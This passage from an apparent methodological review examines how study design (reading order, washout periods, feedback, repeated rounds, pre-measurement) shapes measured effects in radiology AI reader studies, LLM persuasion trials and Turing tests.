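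A second format puts a washout period between the two readings but keeps the order fixed. In *Enhancing Radiologist Efficiency with AI* (Cotena, Ayobi and colleagues, 2024), three radiologists read 100 chest scans without AI and, a month later, read them again with software that detects tears in the wall of the aorta. Several of the researchers work for the software's maker. The average time per scan fell from 21.2 to 14.2 seconds, and accuracy stayed near 98%. Because all three radiologists used the AI second, some of the time saving may come from practice with the workstation and from having seen the scans before.

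The study's result on waiting times depends less on the order. The software also moved suspected tears to the front of the queue, and the average wait before a radiologist confirmed one fell from 15.8 minutes to 5.1. Most of that reduction comes from the sorting, because putting the 33 correctly flagged scans first would have cut the average wait to between 6 and 8 minutes even if the radiologists had read no faster.

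Some researchers deliberately fix the order of the readings. In the pilot study *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, five radiologists read 90 chest X-rays under four conditions, always starting without AI so that its output couldn't influence their unaided reading. This order protects the unaided score, but the aided score then includes any benefit from practice.

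The third format is a full crossover, which balances the two conditions across sessions. In *A multicenter study of artificial intelligence-aided software* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2023), each of 16 radiologists read 30 prostate MRI scans, 15 with AI and 15 without. Four weeks later they read the same scans with the conditions swapped. AI raised sensitivity to individual tumours from 40.1% to 59.0% and specificity for patients from 57.7% to 71.7%, and it cut the median reading time from 423 seconds to 185.

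Sun and colleagues analyzed the aided and unaided readings as if they came from separate sets of scans, which loses much of the precision gained by reading each scan twice. They also list no test for differences between the sessions, which might have given some indication of whether practice or memory mattered.

Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, used a similar crossover with nine radiologists and 20 brain scans, with an average of 45 days between sessions. To test whether the AI's false alarms mislead readers, they included ten scans on which it had raised at least one. Balancing the full set of scans does not guarantee balance in a subset, and the random split into two sets put four of these ten scans in one and six in the other. If all nine readers had AI help with the same set first, a fifth of any difference between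 the sessions would remain in the comparison on these ten scans, which mattered most to the study.

### How long researchers wait

Many studies that researchers call crossovers do not vary the order. Nuutinen and Leskelä (2023), in *Systematic review of the performance evaluation of clinicians*, counted 12 crossovers among 29 experiments. They cite only ten of the 12, and elsewhere list three of those ten as studies in which everyone read all the cases unaided first. At most nine of the 12 therefore meet the definition used for the paralegals.

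The washouts in these studies ranged from a few hours to two months. Nuutinen and Leskelä cite a recommendation of at least two weeks but warn against waiting too long, because readers may gain experience or change their diagnostic criteria in the meantime.

*Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer* (Zhao, Packer and colleagues, 2025), a later review of 34 reader studies, found that waiting about a month between readings has become the convention. In four studies, readers revised their answers with AI immediately, and another four reported no safeguard against rereading. Two showed readers different scans in each condition. Of the remaining 24, 15 waited about a month. Waits in the other nine ranged from two to six hours (one study) to six months (two studies).

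Zhao and colleagues combined 23 of the studies and estimated that AI raises sensitivity from 67% to 79% and specificity from 82% to 87%. They judged half of the 34 studies to be at some risk of bias. The average gains are hard to interpret because the studies differed in the wait between readings and the order of the readings, so practice could explain part of the gain in only some of them.

### What memory does to the estimate

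Nuutinen and Leskelä caution that readers may remember scans, particularly difficult ones, for a long time, but they give no figures for how many scans or how long. Without those figures, nobody can say whether a month is too short or longer than necessary. It is easier to work out which way memory would bias the result.

Researchers usually don't tell readers the correct answers between sessions, so readers remember an earlier opinion rather than the correct answer. A reader who remembers their unaided answer may repeat it when the AI is available, and one who remembers the AI's marks can use them when reading without it. Both effects make the aided and unaided scores more alike.

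Suppose readers find 60% of tumours alone and 80% with AI. A second look straight away would add 5 points even without AI, and practice adds 3 points by the second session. After a month, readers recognise one scan in five and repeat whatever they answered before. The formats would then give these results:

| Format | Found without AI | Found with AI | Apparent gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided, then AI at once | 60% | 85% | 25 |
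| Unaided, then AI a month later | 60% | 78.4% | 18.4 |
| Full crossover, a month apart | 63.2% | 79.2% | 16 |
| Each scan read once, in one condition | 60% | 80% | 20 |

In the crossover, the practice effect cancels out, but clinicians' memory of the cases reduces the measured gain by a fifth. The fixed order with a washout comes closer to the true gain of 20 points only because practice happens to offset part of the memory effect. If the practice effect were larger or the memory effect smaller, the fixed order would overstate the gain.

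Memory can also make a shrunken estimate look more precise. When readers repeat their earlier answers, their two readings differ less by chance, so the confidence interval gets narrower.

Counterbalancing alone does not stop readers' memory of the cases from affecting the results. In *Enhancing radiology workflows through collaborative AI-assisted chest X-ray reporting*, three radiologists read 50 X-rays twice without a formal washout, and the aided reading was equally likely to come first or second. This spreads the effect of memory over both conditions but can still shrink the difference between them. *Integration of Artificial Intelligence Decision Aids to Reduce Workload and Enhance Efficiency* relied on a four-week washout and on withholding biopsy results from readers instead of counterbalancing, and acknowledges that a crossover would have been more rigorous.

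Researchers could test memory directly and fairly simply by mixing new scans into the second session and asking readers which ones they had seen before. They should also compare readers' scores on new and repeated scans of similar difficulty, because having seen a scan before can affect a reader who doesn't consciously recognise it.

### Three designs in one radiology experiment

An experiment by Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz comes close to an indirect test, because it used designs with and without repeated cases. According to *A Dataset for Understanding Radiologist-Artificial Intelligence Collaboration* (Moehring, Kutwal and colleagues, 2025), 227 radiologists assessed 324 past chest X-ray cases with and without AI predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history.

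Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, describes the three designs:

- In the first, 159 radiologists read different cases with and without AI, so they could not remember a case from the other condition.
- In the second, 33 radiologists read each of 60 cases four times, under every combination of AI and clinical history. They did this in separate sessions and in varying orders.
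- In the third, 35 radiologists read 50 cases and then reviewed the same cases again with AI, so the comparison mixes AI with a second look.

*Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* describes the first design in more detail. Each radiologist read 60 randomly chosen cases once, in four blocks of 15. Each block had a different combination of AI and clinical history, with each either provided or withheld, and the blocks came in random order. Radiologists never reread a case, so they could not rely on memory of an earlier reading, but how they worked in one condition could still carry over to the next.

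If memory shrinks the measured effect, AI should help more in the first design than in the second. If second looks inflate the effect, AI should help most in the third. Martin pools the three designs and reports average accuracy of 90.1% without AI and 90.6% with it. A one-point bias from the format could reverse the sign of this half-point gain.

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, likewise found that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average, whereas clinical histories did. They attribute the lack of improvement from AI to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight, and they treated the predictions as independent of their own observations, although both came partly from the same X-ray.

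Martin's results for each design are about a different question, who gains from AI. Among equally accurate radiologists, those whose confidence was closer to their accuracy gained more. For each standard deviation of this trait, the extra gain was 0.48 points in the first design, 0.15 in the second and 0.81 in the third. The gap between the second and third designs is just under two standard errors, so it may be due to chance. But people who know which of their answers are doubtful might also make better use of a second look, with or without AI. If so, the third design would overstate how much this trait helps people work with AI.

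### Whose opinion comes first

Order also matters within a single decision. People tend to stay close to the first answer they see, which is called anchoring. A clinician who sees the AI's diagnosis first may anchor on it, while one who commits to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's may be reluctant to change it.

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared using AI before and after answering, with 70 American doctors, almost all in internal medicine. The doctors had an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients, using a version of GPT-4 that the researchers had instructed to compare its reasoning with the doctor's. In the AI-first group, 27 doctors gave the case to the AI and saw its analysis before answering. In the AI-second group, 43 doctors answered using ordinary resources such as Google, gave the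 AI the case and their answers, and could then revise those answers. Graders scored each answer without knowing which group it came from.

| Condition | Average score | Gain over unaided, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 75% | | |
| AI second | 82% | 6.8 | 4.0 to 9.6 |
| AI first | 85% | 9.9 | 4.7 to 15 |

The AI-first group scored 3.0 points higher than the other group (interval −1.7 to 7.6, *p* = 0.22). Everett and colleagues planned the trial to detect a 10-point difference, so the result is compatible with no difference or with a moderate advantage for AI first. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most for the patient, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (interval 1.1 to 16). However, that score was one of several outcomes the researchers compared, and they describe the trial as exploratory.

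The unaided scores in the table come from the AI-second group's initial answers. The 6.8-point gain is the change in the same doctors' scores after they used AI, so it includes any benefit from a second look, as in the chest X-ray study, while the 9.9-point gain is a comparison between different doctors. The AI-second doctors knew they would get help and may have put less effort into their initial answers, which would inflate both gains. There is little sign of lower effort, because unaided doctors in an earlier trial with the same cases had a median score of 74%.

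Everett and colleagues randomised sessions of up to five people rather than individual doctors. As a result, the groups differed in size and somewhat in where their doctors came from. Stanford doctors made up 7% of the AI-first group and 21% of the AI-second group. The analysis allowed for differences between doctors and between cases, but if people in the same session also resembled each other, the intervals are slightly too narrow.

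Anchoring also affected the AI. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses in 48% of AI-second cases, but in only 3% of AI-first cases. In the AI-second workflow, the AI had received the doctor's answers, which sometimes influenced it even when its instructions were to disregard them. A second opinion influenced by the first is less likely to catch the doctor's mistakes. Developers could avoid this by having the AI analyse the case before it receives the doctor's answer, even if the doctor sees the analysis later.

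The trial provides less evidence about anchoring in doctors. Everett and colleagues suggest that AI advice is more persuasive when it comes first, but we can't tell from their scores whether this is harmful, because the AI was usually right. The AI averaged 87% on its own, higher than either group of doctors, so staying close to its answer would normally raise a doctor's score.

Suppose a doctor and an AI disagree, one of them is right, and the doctor adopts the AI's answer 80% of the time if it comes first and 50% if it comes second. If the AI is right in two thirds of these disagreements, the doctor ends up right 60% of the time with AI first and 50% with AI second. If the AI is right in only one third, the doctor ends up right 40% of the time with AI first and still 50% with AI second. The better order depends on how often the AI is right when it disagrees with the doctor, so a trial with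 one AI system and six cases can't show which order is better for other systems or cases.

In their aneurysm study, Kim and colleagues told readers to look at the AI's marks before the original images. Working alone, the three least experienced readers were certain there was no aneurysm in 63% of the places that the AI had wrongly marked. With AI, this fell to 23%. For the three most experienced readers, the figure was 63% in both conditions. Across all scans, the inexperienced readers' sensitivity rose from 69% to 100% with AI, while their specificity fell from 81% to 66%, although chance could explain the fall. Because no group saw the AI's marks second, the study can't separate the effect of the order from the effect of the marks themselves.

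Other comparisons of the two orders are also inconclusive. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), physicians who used AI while making a diagnosis did about as well as those who consulted it afterwards, and sometimes better. *Who Goes First?* (2022) tested 19 participants on medical images. Those who immediately saw the AI's advice rated it useful for 36% of images, compared with 17% for those who first made a provisional diagnosis (*p* = 0.11). The difference was under 10 percentage points for the first five images but as large as 30 for the last five. If the difference really does grow over a session, a study with only a few images would miss most of it.

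### Seeing the AI fail early or late

Another kind of order is the sequence in which an AI's good and bad answers appear. In *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction*, Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of this order in two experiments with 713 people recruited online. Participants saw heavily blurred photographs, each with a box that an image classifier had supposedly placed around a face, and had six seconds to confirm the box or move it. The classifier was fictitious, so the researchers could decide when it made mistakes.

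In the first experiment, 359 people judged 40 images, and the classifier's box was right on 60% of them. The classifier improved from 40% right in the first half to 80% in the second for one group, deteriorated from 80% to 40% for another, and stayed at 60% for a third. The order made almost no difference to how accurately people placed the box, with averages of 75% or 76% in all three groups.

The order of the classifier's mistakes had a small effect on how far people went along with them. On difficult images with a misplaced box, the participants' final box overlapped the classifier's by 19% in the group that saw it improve and by 24% in the other two. Pesenti and colleagues interpret this as a lasting effect of early failures, which made people rely on the classifier less. Fatigue is another possible explanation. The improving classifier made three quarters of its mistakes in the first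 half of the session and the deteriorating one made three quarters in the second half, and people may have been more willing to accept misplaced boxes later on because they were tired.

The second experiment had two sessions. In the first, the classifier was right 40%, 60% or 80% of the time, depending on the group. In the second, all 354 participants saw the same images and the classifier was right 60% of the time. The three groups then agreed with it 63%, 62% and 61% of the time, with no significant effect of order. But participants had been told that the classifier was updated between the sessions, which gave them a reason to set aside what they had learned about it. The result suggests little carryover to a new version of a system, but is weaker evidence about carryover when people know that the AI is the same.

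These results are compatible with the evidence of anchoring in medicine. Participants always saw the classifier's answer before giving their own, so neither experiment tested whether people should answer before seeing it. The task was also probably less sensitive to order than diagnosis is. People could often tell whether a box was in the right place by looking for the face, and they rejected most of the misplaced boxes. A doctor usually can't check an AI's diagnosis that quickly. The only order effect on agreement appeared on the difficult images, where people had less evidence of their own, which suggests that order could matter more in hard medical cases.

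The classifier's high error rate may also have weakened the effect. Even the group that began with the better classifier saw it fail on one image in five during the first half, so participants had little time to start trusting it. Medical AI is often far more accurate, which gives people more time to become dependent on it before it makes its first serious mistake.

Pesenti and colleagues also cite an experiment by Nourani and colleagues in which people who saw an AI succeed early relied on it too much and made more mistakes. Before the first session, Kim and colleagues showed all nine readers five practice scans on which the AI was right, partly to build trust in it. That may have made the inexperienced readers easier to mislead. Researchers could test this by including a false alarm in the practice scans for a randomly chosen half of the readers.

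## A ten-question quiz with human and AI persuaders

In the blurred-photograph experiments, the order of a classifier's mistakes had little effect on how much people followed it. But that classifier could only draw a box, and a chatbot can also argue for its wrong answers. Researchers who run persuasion trials have to decide how many times each person interacts with the same persuader, how often the persuader is wrong and whether the person finds out.

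Most experiments on persuasion by language models put each participant in a single condition, according to the survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (Rogiers, Noels and colleagues, 2024). But a condition can last for many questions, and a persuader's influence can change during that time.

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Jiacheng Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025; often cited under Philipp Schoenegger, another lead author) reports a trial long enough to show such a change. The researchers recruited 1,242 Americans online, of whom 888 took a quiz of ten two-choice questions and 354 acted as persuaders. They randomly assigned each quiz taker a human persuader, a chatbot running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, or no persuader. The persuader stayed the same for all ten questions.

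For each question, the study randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right answer or the wrong one. The persuader and quiz taker then chatted for two to three minutes. The 50 most successful human persuaders and the most accurate quiz takers each earned a £10 bonus, twice the basic fee. Quiz takers knew that their partner could be a person or an AI and might not be helpful.

The main outcome was compliance, the share of questions on which a quiz taker gave the answer the persuader wanted. It averaged 67.5% with Claude and 59.9% with human persuaders, a difference of 7.6 points (95% interval 4.7 to 10.6).

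People would sometimes have chosen the persuader's answer anyway, so some of this compliance isn't persuasion. If 70% of people would get a question right unaided, a persuader with no influence would score 70% when assigned the right answer and 30% when assigned the wrong one. If right and wrong answers are assigned equally often, the average is 50%, however hard the question is. Measured from 50%, Claude's influence was 17.5 percentage points and the humans' was 9.9.

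### Claude's shrinking lead

Claude's lead over the human persuaders shrank during the quiz. When Jiacheng Liu and colleagues fitted a straight line to compliance by question number, Claude began about 13 points ahead, and its lead fell by about 1 point with each further question. Compliance with human persuaders stayed flat.

A study that asked each person one question would therefore report a lead of about 13 points, and one that asked five would report about 11. Over ten questions, the line averages

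13 − (0 + 1 + … + 9)/10 = 8.5 points

This is close to the measured 7.6 points. The difference may be due to rounding, or the 13 may be the line's value one step before the first question, which would make the average 7.5.

The one-question figure is a sound measure of how persuasive Claude is to someone who has just met it, but that is a different question. It would also be much less precise. With 354 people in each group, its 95% interval would run from about 6 to 20 points.

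Extending the line beyond the quiz's ten questions would be a mistake. The line would put Claude level with humans at question 14 and 6 points behind at question 20, but a curve that levels off might fit the data about as well. Compliance is also unlikely to keep falling at the same rate, because people who have stopped believing Claude's false claims have no more trust in them to lose.

Compliance with human persuaders stayed flat, which helps rule out some explanations for the decline with Claude. If quiz takers had become tired or bored, compliance would probably have changed in both groups. Something about Claude's arguments, or about how people responded to them, must have caused the decline.

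Each quiz taker kept the same persuader throughout, so any distrust of Claude could not affect the human persuaders' scores. It could have if everyone had spent five questions with each, in random order. If Claude's false claims then made people 4 points less compliant with the human who came next, and human persuaders had no such effect, the study would overstate Claude's lead by 2 points under the crossover formula.

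### True and false advice in the same quiz

Claude's lead was 10.3 points when the persuader argued for the wrong answer and only 3.5 points when it argued for the right one. The decline also differed. Combining the averages and slopes that Jiacheng Liu and colleagues report gives approximate compliance at each end of the quiz:

| Persuader and advice | First question | Tenth question |
|---|---|---|
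| Claude, false advice | 53% | 39% |
| Human, false advice | 35% | 35% |
| Claude, true advice | 91% | 87% |
| Human, true advice | 84% | 86% |

Only the fall from 53% to 39% is statistically distinguishable from no change. It accounts for more than three quarters of Claude's overall decline.

The researchers' choice to make half of the advice false affects both the size of Claude's lead and how it changes. With true advice alone, a ten-question study might have found a lead of 3 or 4 points and little sign of decline. Even that lead is uncertain, because it lost statistical significance when the researchers excluded questions that almost everyone got right unaided. With false advice alone, the lead would probably have started higher and fallen faster. Reweighting the two averages isn't enough to predict the result for another mixture, because each false claim may change how people respond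 to later true ones.

Some evidence suggests that resisting a false claim from Claude makes quiz takers less compliant with it afterwards. In some cases, a quiz taker remained at least 80% confident of the right answer after Claude had argued for the wrong one. Overall compliance with Claude was 72.6% before such a case and 60.5% afterwards. This comparison was exploratory, and people who resist one false claim may be harder to persuade in general. But that should also be true of people with human persuaders, whose compliance hardly changed, from 60.0% to 59.1%.

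Quiz takers might also have tired of Claude's style. A newer Claude model counted an average of 5.3 kinds of repeated phrasing or argument in Claude's chats and 3.1 in the human persuaders'. Quiz takers usually recognised that Claude was an AI, but this may not explain the decline. About half of those with a human persuader also thought they were talking to an AI, and their compliance with false advice did not fall significantly.

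The researchers ran a second study with DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model. This study had a group working alone but no human persuaders, so they compared DeepSeek with the humans from the first study, using only the two question types that both studies included. Overall compliance was 62.6% with DeepSeek and 59.3% with the humans, a difference that could be due to chance. The difference was clearer for false advice, where compliance was 34.7% with DeepSeek and 28.2% with the humans.

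Participants were not randomly assigned to the two studies, so differences between the samples could explain some of these gaps. Questions about finance and conspiracy theories had also replaced the forecasting questions. If people judge a persuader by its earlier claims, this change could have affected how they responded to the questions that both quizzes shared. DeepSeek's compliance also fell by about 0.8 points a question, which makes it more likely that the decline with Claude was real. However, DeepSeek's lead over humans is weaker evidence than Claude's because it comes from a comparison between studies.

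### Advisers with good and bad records

The quiz study assigned every persuader false advice about half the time, so it couldn't compare reliable persuaders with unreliable ones. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) varied reliability in four experiments.

Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and rated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and could change their answers. To establish a record, the adviser argued for the right answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations, depending on the group. In the fifth conversation, the adviser always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers recorded how often participants switched to the adviser's answer.

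The first three experiments used undergraduates and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The fourth used people recruited online, who received advice from either GPT-5 or another participant. The table shows the share of people who switched in the fifth conversation.

| Experiment and adviser | Feedback after each conversation | Always right before | Right half the time | Always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
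| 1, GPT-4.5 | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2, GPT-4.5 | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3, GPT-4.5 | Yes | 67% | | 21% |
| 3, GPT-4.5 | No | 38% | | 48% |
| 4, GPT-5 | Yes | 90% | 55% | |
| 4, human | Yes | 51% | 45% | |

When participants learned the right answer after each conversation, they were much less likely to follow an adviser that had been wrong. Without this feedback, the adviser's record made no detectable difference. The first two experiments took place at different times, but the same pattern appeared in the third, where feedback was randomly assigned.

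Success rates were lower in the third experiment because the last question was the one the participant was most confident of having answered correctly. In the first two experiments, it was one the participant was unsure about. Differences between the questions also make trends within a session hard to interpret. In the first experiment, the adviser that was always wrong persuaded 35% of people who disagreed with it in the fourth conversation and 61% in the fifth. Participants knew less about the fifth question, which probably explains the increase better than regained trust does.

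Jones and colleagues corrected this in the fourth experiment by drawing all five questions from the same pool, so it is the best experiment to compare with the quiz. In the group whose adviser was right half the time, GPT-5 persuaded 74% of people who disagreed with it in the first conversation, and human advisers persuaded 50%. By the fifth conversation, GPT-5 persuaded 55% and human advisers 45%, so the AI's lead shrank from 24 points to 10. Among people whose adviser had always been right, the AI's lead in the fifth conversation was 39 points.

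Each group ended with only 53 to 77 people, and the 10-point lead is compatible with no lead. But the difference between 10 and 39 points is unlikely to be due to chance. Two five-conversation trials of the same model could lead to very different conclusions about how far it outperforms human persuaders, depending on how often the researchers have it argue for the truth.

One weakness of the experiment is that people who could not find a human partner within three minutes were moved to the AI group, and they made up 47% of it. They might have differed from the others, for example in the time of day they took part, but excluding them did not change the main results.

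Human advisers gained almost nothing from a good record. Jones and colleagues suggest that these advisers often couldn't explain the answers they had been told to defend. Even when arguing for the right answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with 5% for GPT-5. A participant who learns that the adviser was right but remembers a bad explanation may reasonably attribute the correct answer to luck.

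### Why feedback matters

Jones and colleagues' choice of questions helps explain why people needed feedback. In the first two experiments, the four conversations that established the record covered questions the participant had answered confidently, two correctly and two wrongly.

An adviser that is always right agrees with the participant on the first pair of questions and disagrees on the second. An adviser that is always wrong does the reverse. Both advisers agree with the participant twice and disagree twice, and the participant is equally confident in all four answers. Unless the arguments show which adviser is which, the participant can't tell them apart until someone reveals the correct answers.

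The researchers balanced agreement because earlier experiments suggested that people use it to judge advisers. Outside the laboratory, someone who knows a subject well will usually be right when confident, so an adviser who keeps disagreeing with them is probably unreliable. The experiments without feedback may therefore understate how well knowledgeable people can detect a bad adviser. They are a better guide to subjects on which people are often confident and wrong. In these experiments, 45% of the answers participants gave with at least 90% confidence were incorrect.

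The quiz appears to conflict with these results because quiz takers became less compliant with Claude even though they seem to have learned the correct answers only at the debriefing. But many of them did not need to be told the answers. People working alone got 70% of the quiz questions right, compared with about half in the experiments on advisers' records. A quiz taker whose partner argues that the first man on the moon was called Lassie Armstrong, one of the quiz's false answers, can recognise a bad adviser without help from the researchers.

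Several other differences could have made quiz takers more alert. They could earn money for correct answers, the researchers had warned them that their partner might be an AI, and they answered ten questions rather than five.

The results may also conflict less than they seem to. In the quiz, compliance with Claude fell by about a point per question, or about 4 points between the first question and the fifth. The experiment without feedback had only 43 people with an adviser that was right half the time. At a success rate of 88%, the standard error is about 5 points, so the experiment could not have detected a 4-point decline. Even the estimated difference between the adviser that was always right and the one that was always wrong is uncertain by about 13 points in either direction. The experiments show that feedback makes a large difference to how much people adapt, but people may still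 adapt somewhat without it.

The results differ more clearly on what happens after people notice a mistake. In the third experiment, participants without feedback accepted true advice more often than false advice during the first four conversations (81% against 48%). Yet those who had resisted the false advice were no more sceptical in the fifth conversation. In the quiz, people who confidently rejected a false claim complied less afterwards. Jones and colleagues suggest that their participants were confident enough to keep their own answers but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable. This explanation fits difficult questions better than a topic like the moon landing.

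In both studies the model remembered earlier conversations, so its own behaviour could also change during a session. GPT-4.5 sometimes abandoned the position it was supposed to defend. Across the experiments, AI advisers did this in 0.8% of first conversations and 9.0% of fifth conversations, almost always when defending a false answer. Part of the increase came from the third experiment, in which the fifth conversation always required the model to argue against someone who was confidently right. GPT-5 never conceded in 702 conversations. The same problem might partly explain Claude's decline in the quiz, and researchers could check this by counting how often it gave up at each question.

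### Attitudes before and after a conversation

Many persuasion trials give each person only one conversation and measure their opinion before and after it. In a 2025 experiment by Salvi and colleagues, people debated online against either a human or GPT-4. According to Reason's *AI Chatbots Might Already Be Better Than Humans at Debating*, the experiment assigned opponents at random and gave some debaters, human and AI, personal details about the other side. In a 2024 study, Costello and colleagues had people talk with a chatbot about a conspiracy theory they believed in and measured how much their belief changed, but did not compare the chatbot with human persuaders.

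A trial with one conversation avoids carryover from earlier ones. But it measures an AI's persuasiveness when people have no experience of its mistakes, which is when Claude's lead in the quiz was largest. Such a trial may overstate an AI's long-run influence, depending on how the AI behaves in later conversations. Jones and colleagues expected people to start out wary and gain trust in an adviser that proved reliable. Instead, in the first conversation, GPT-5 persuaded 83% of those who disagreed with it. From that starting point, mistakes could reduce its influence far more than a good record could increase it.

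*AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison of AI with skilled human persuaders. It covers four studies, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people in Britain. In the first three studies, people rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions. Within the same study, the AI moved attitudes 6.0 points further than the debaters did.

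The researchers call the studies between-subject, but most people had several conversations within a study, each on a different issue. The statistical model adjusts for the number of previous conversations, but it treats their effect as the same for the AI's results and the humans'. That would have been wrong in the quiz, where only Claude's influence declined. The AI's advantage was present in people's first sessions, so repetition did not create it but could have changed its size.

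Only the fourth study limited everyone to one conversation. The AI and professional fundraisers each tried to persuade people to give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a control group, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and the fundraisers raised it by 7 pence. The outcome was a single decision about real money, so participants had no earlier answer to be consistent with. But the researchers asked beforehand how willing participants were to donate, which could have made participants think about giving.

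### Whether asking first changes the answer

Asking people for their opinion before a conversation could shrink the measured effect if they try to stay consistent with their first answer, or enlarge it if they guess that the researchers want a change and report one.

A control group solves part of this problem. Hackenburg and colleagues had some people talk to a chatbot about a neutral subject and asked them the same questions before and after. Let *q* be the change caused by being asked twice, *t* the persuader's effect on someone who was not asked first, and *i* the amount by which asking first alters that effect. The difference between the persuaded group and the control group is then

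(*q* + *t* + *i*) − *q* = *t* + *i*

Comparing against the control group removes *q* but leaves *i*. If people resist changing a stated opinion, *i* is negative and the trial underestimates the persuader's effect. Researchers could measure *i* by randomly assigning some people in both groups to skip the first questions, which is known as a Solomon four-group design.

The survey experiments described earlier usually found slightly smaller effects when people answered more than once. A 14-minute conversation may be different, since it gives people a reason they can point to for changing their minds. The form of the first measurement could also matter, because writing down reasons may commit people more strongly than moving a slider does. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), an earlier trial led by Hackenburg, asked people to both rate their attitude and explain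 it in writing before the conversation.

Comparisons between persuaders are less sensitive to asking first than the effects themselves are. Suppose that asking first shrinks every effect by a fifth, and that a trial measures effects of 12 points for an AI and 6 for a human. The true effects would be 15 and 7.5, so the AI would still be twice as persuasive, but its lead would be 7.5 points rather than 6. Asking first would reverse the ranking only if it affected the results for the two persuaders very differently.

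Researchers keep the first measurement because it greatly reduces the number of participants they need. If people's answers before and after have a correlation of 0.8, adjusting for the first answer removes 64% of the variance, so a trial needs only about a third as many people.

The first answer also shows how far people can move. In the third of the experiments on advisers' records, conversations moved people's confidence 53 points towards the AI's answer when the AI disagreed with them, and 8 points away from it when the AI agreed. Jones and colleagues think their effects were so much larger than other studies' partly because their adviser always disagreed in the final conversation. In the policy studies, the AI's lead over humans was 8.7 points among people who started out relatively opposed to the position and 3.7 among those relatively in favour. A trial that recruits opponents of a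 policy will therefore report more persuasion, and a larger lead for the AI, than one that recruits everybody.

### What remains months later

The quiz and the experiments on advisers' records measured only immediate persuasion. Costello and colleagues found that belief in the conspiracy theories was still lower two months after the conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again 5 to 10 months after they had discussed a policy. Among the 2,782 who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero.

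After ten months, the AI was still ahead by 1.5 points (0.5 to 2.4), down from 5.6 points immediately after the same conversations. Trials measuring attitudes at either time would show that the AI was more persuasive, but their estimates of its lead would differ almost fourfold. In the donation study, neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new decision about four and a half months later.

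The researchers argue that participants' wish to please them can't easily explain an effect that lasts for months. The argument is good for the 1.9 points that remained, but it is weaker for the 11 points that disappeared, because a wish to please would also fade. Real persuasion can fade too, when people forget the arguments or hear the other side, so the follow-up can't distinguish between the two explanations.

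### Persuaders who talk to many people

Human persuaders also change with time. In the quiz, each persuader had only one quiz taker, so the flat line for humans could reflect two opposite trends, such as persuaders improving while quiz takers grew more sceptical. In the policy studies, the average debater had 18 conversations and the average professional fundraiser about 50. Hackenburg and colleagues found no decline in persuaders' effectiveness across their conversations. Fatigue therefore doesn't seem to explain the AI's advantage, although practice could have offset some of the fatigue.

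Persuaders had little chance to learn from practice, because at first nobody told them how much they had changed anyone's mind. In the second study, 43 of the debaters returned and spent eight hours with a coaching tool. It let them argue with the AI, see how much each of their earlier conversations had changed the other person's mind, and read what the AI would have written in their place. Afterwards their messages were 19% longer and they made 54% more factual claims per conversation, but their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point (−0.5 to 2.5).

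All the debaters did the coached round second, so this small gain includes any benefit from practice. It may also reflect who returned, since the most motivated debaters were probably the most likely to come back. Both effects would tend to make the coaching look better than it was. The coaching lasted only eight hours, but even the top of the interval is less than half the 6-point deficit the debaters started with.

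The rules of the chat made much more difference than coaching did. The AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero (−1.7 to 1.6). The platform also stopped human persuaders from pasting in text or typing while they waited for a reply, which kept them from using AI but may have slowed them down. If debaters could have pasted in prepared arguments, they might have closed some of the gap without any limit on the AI.

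## Turing tests with one or two partners and repeated rounds

In a Turing test, a judge exchanges text messages with a hidden partner, called a witness, and decides whether the witness is a human or a machine. The mathematician Alan Turing proposed the test in 1950 as a substitute for asking whether machines can think. In a two-party test, the judge talks to one witness. In a three-party test, which is closer to Turing's description, the judge talks to a human and a machine at the same time and decides which is the human. Recent studies have set the passing mark at 50% in both formats, although 50% means something different in each.

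### What 50% means in each format

In a three-party test, exactly one of the two witnesses is human, so a judge who guesses will be right half the time, however trusting or suspicious the judge is.

In a two-party test, a judge who can't tell humans from machines might be suspicious and call every witness a machine, which gives the machine a pass rate of 0%, or trusting and call every witness human, which gives it 100%. A pass rate of 50% is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how often judges correctly identify real humans.

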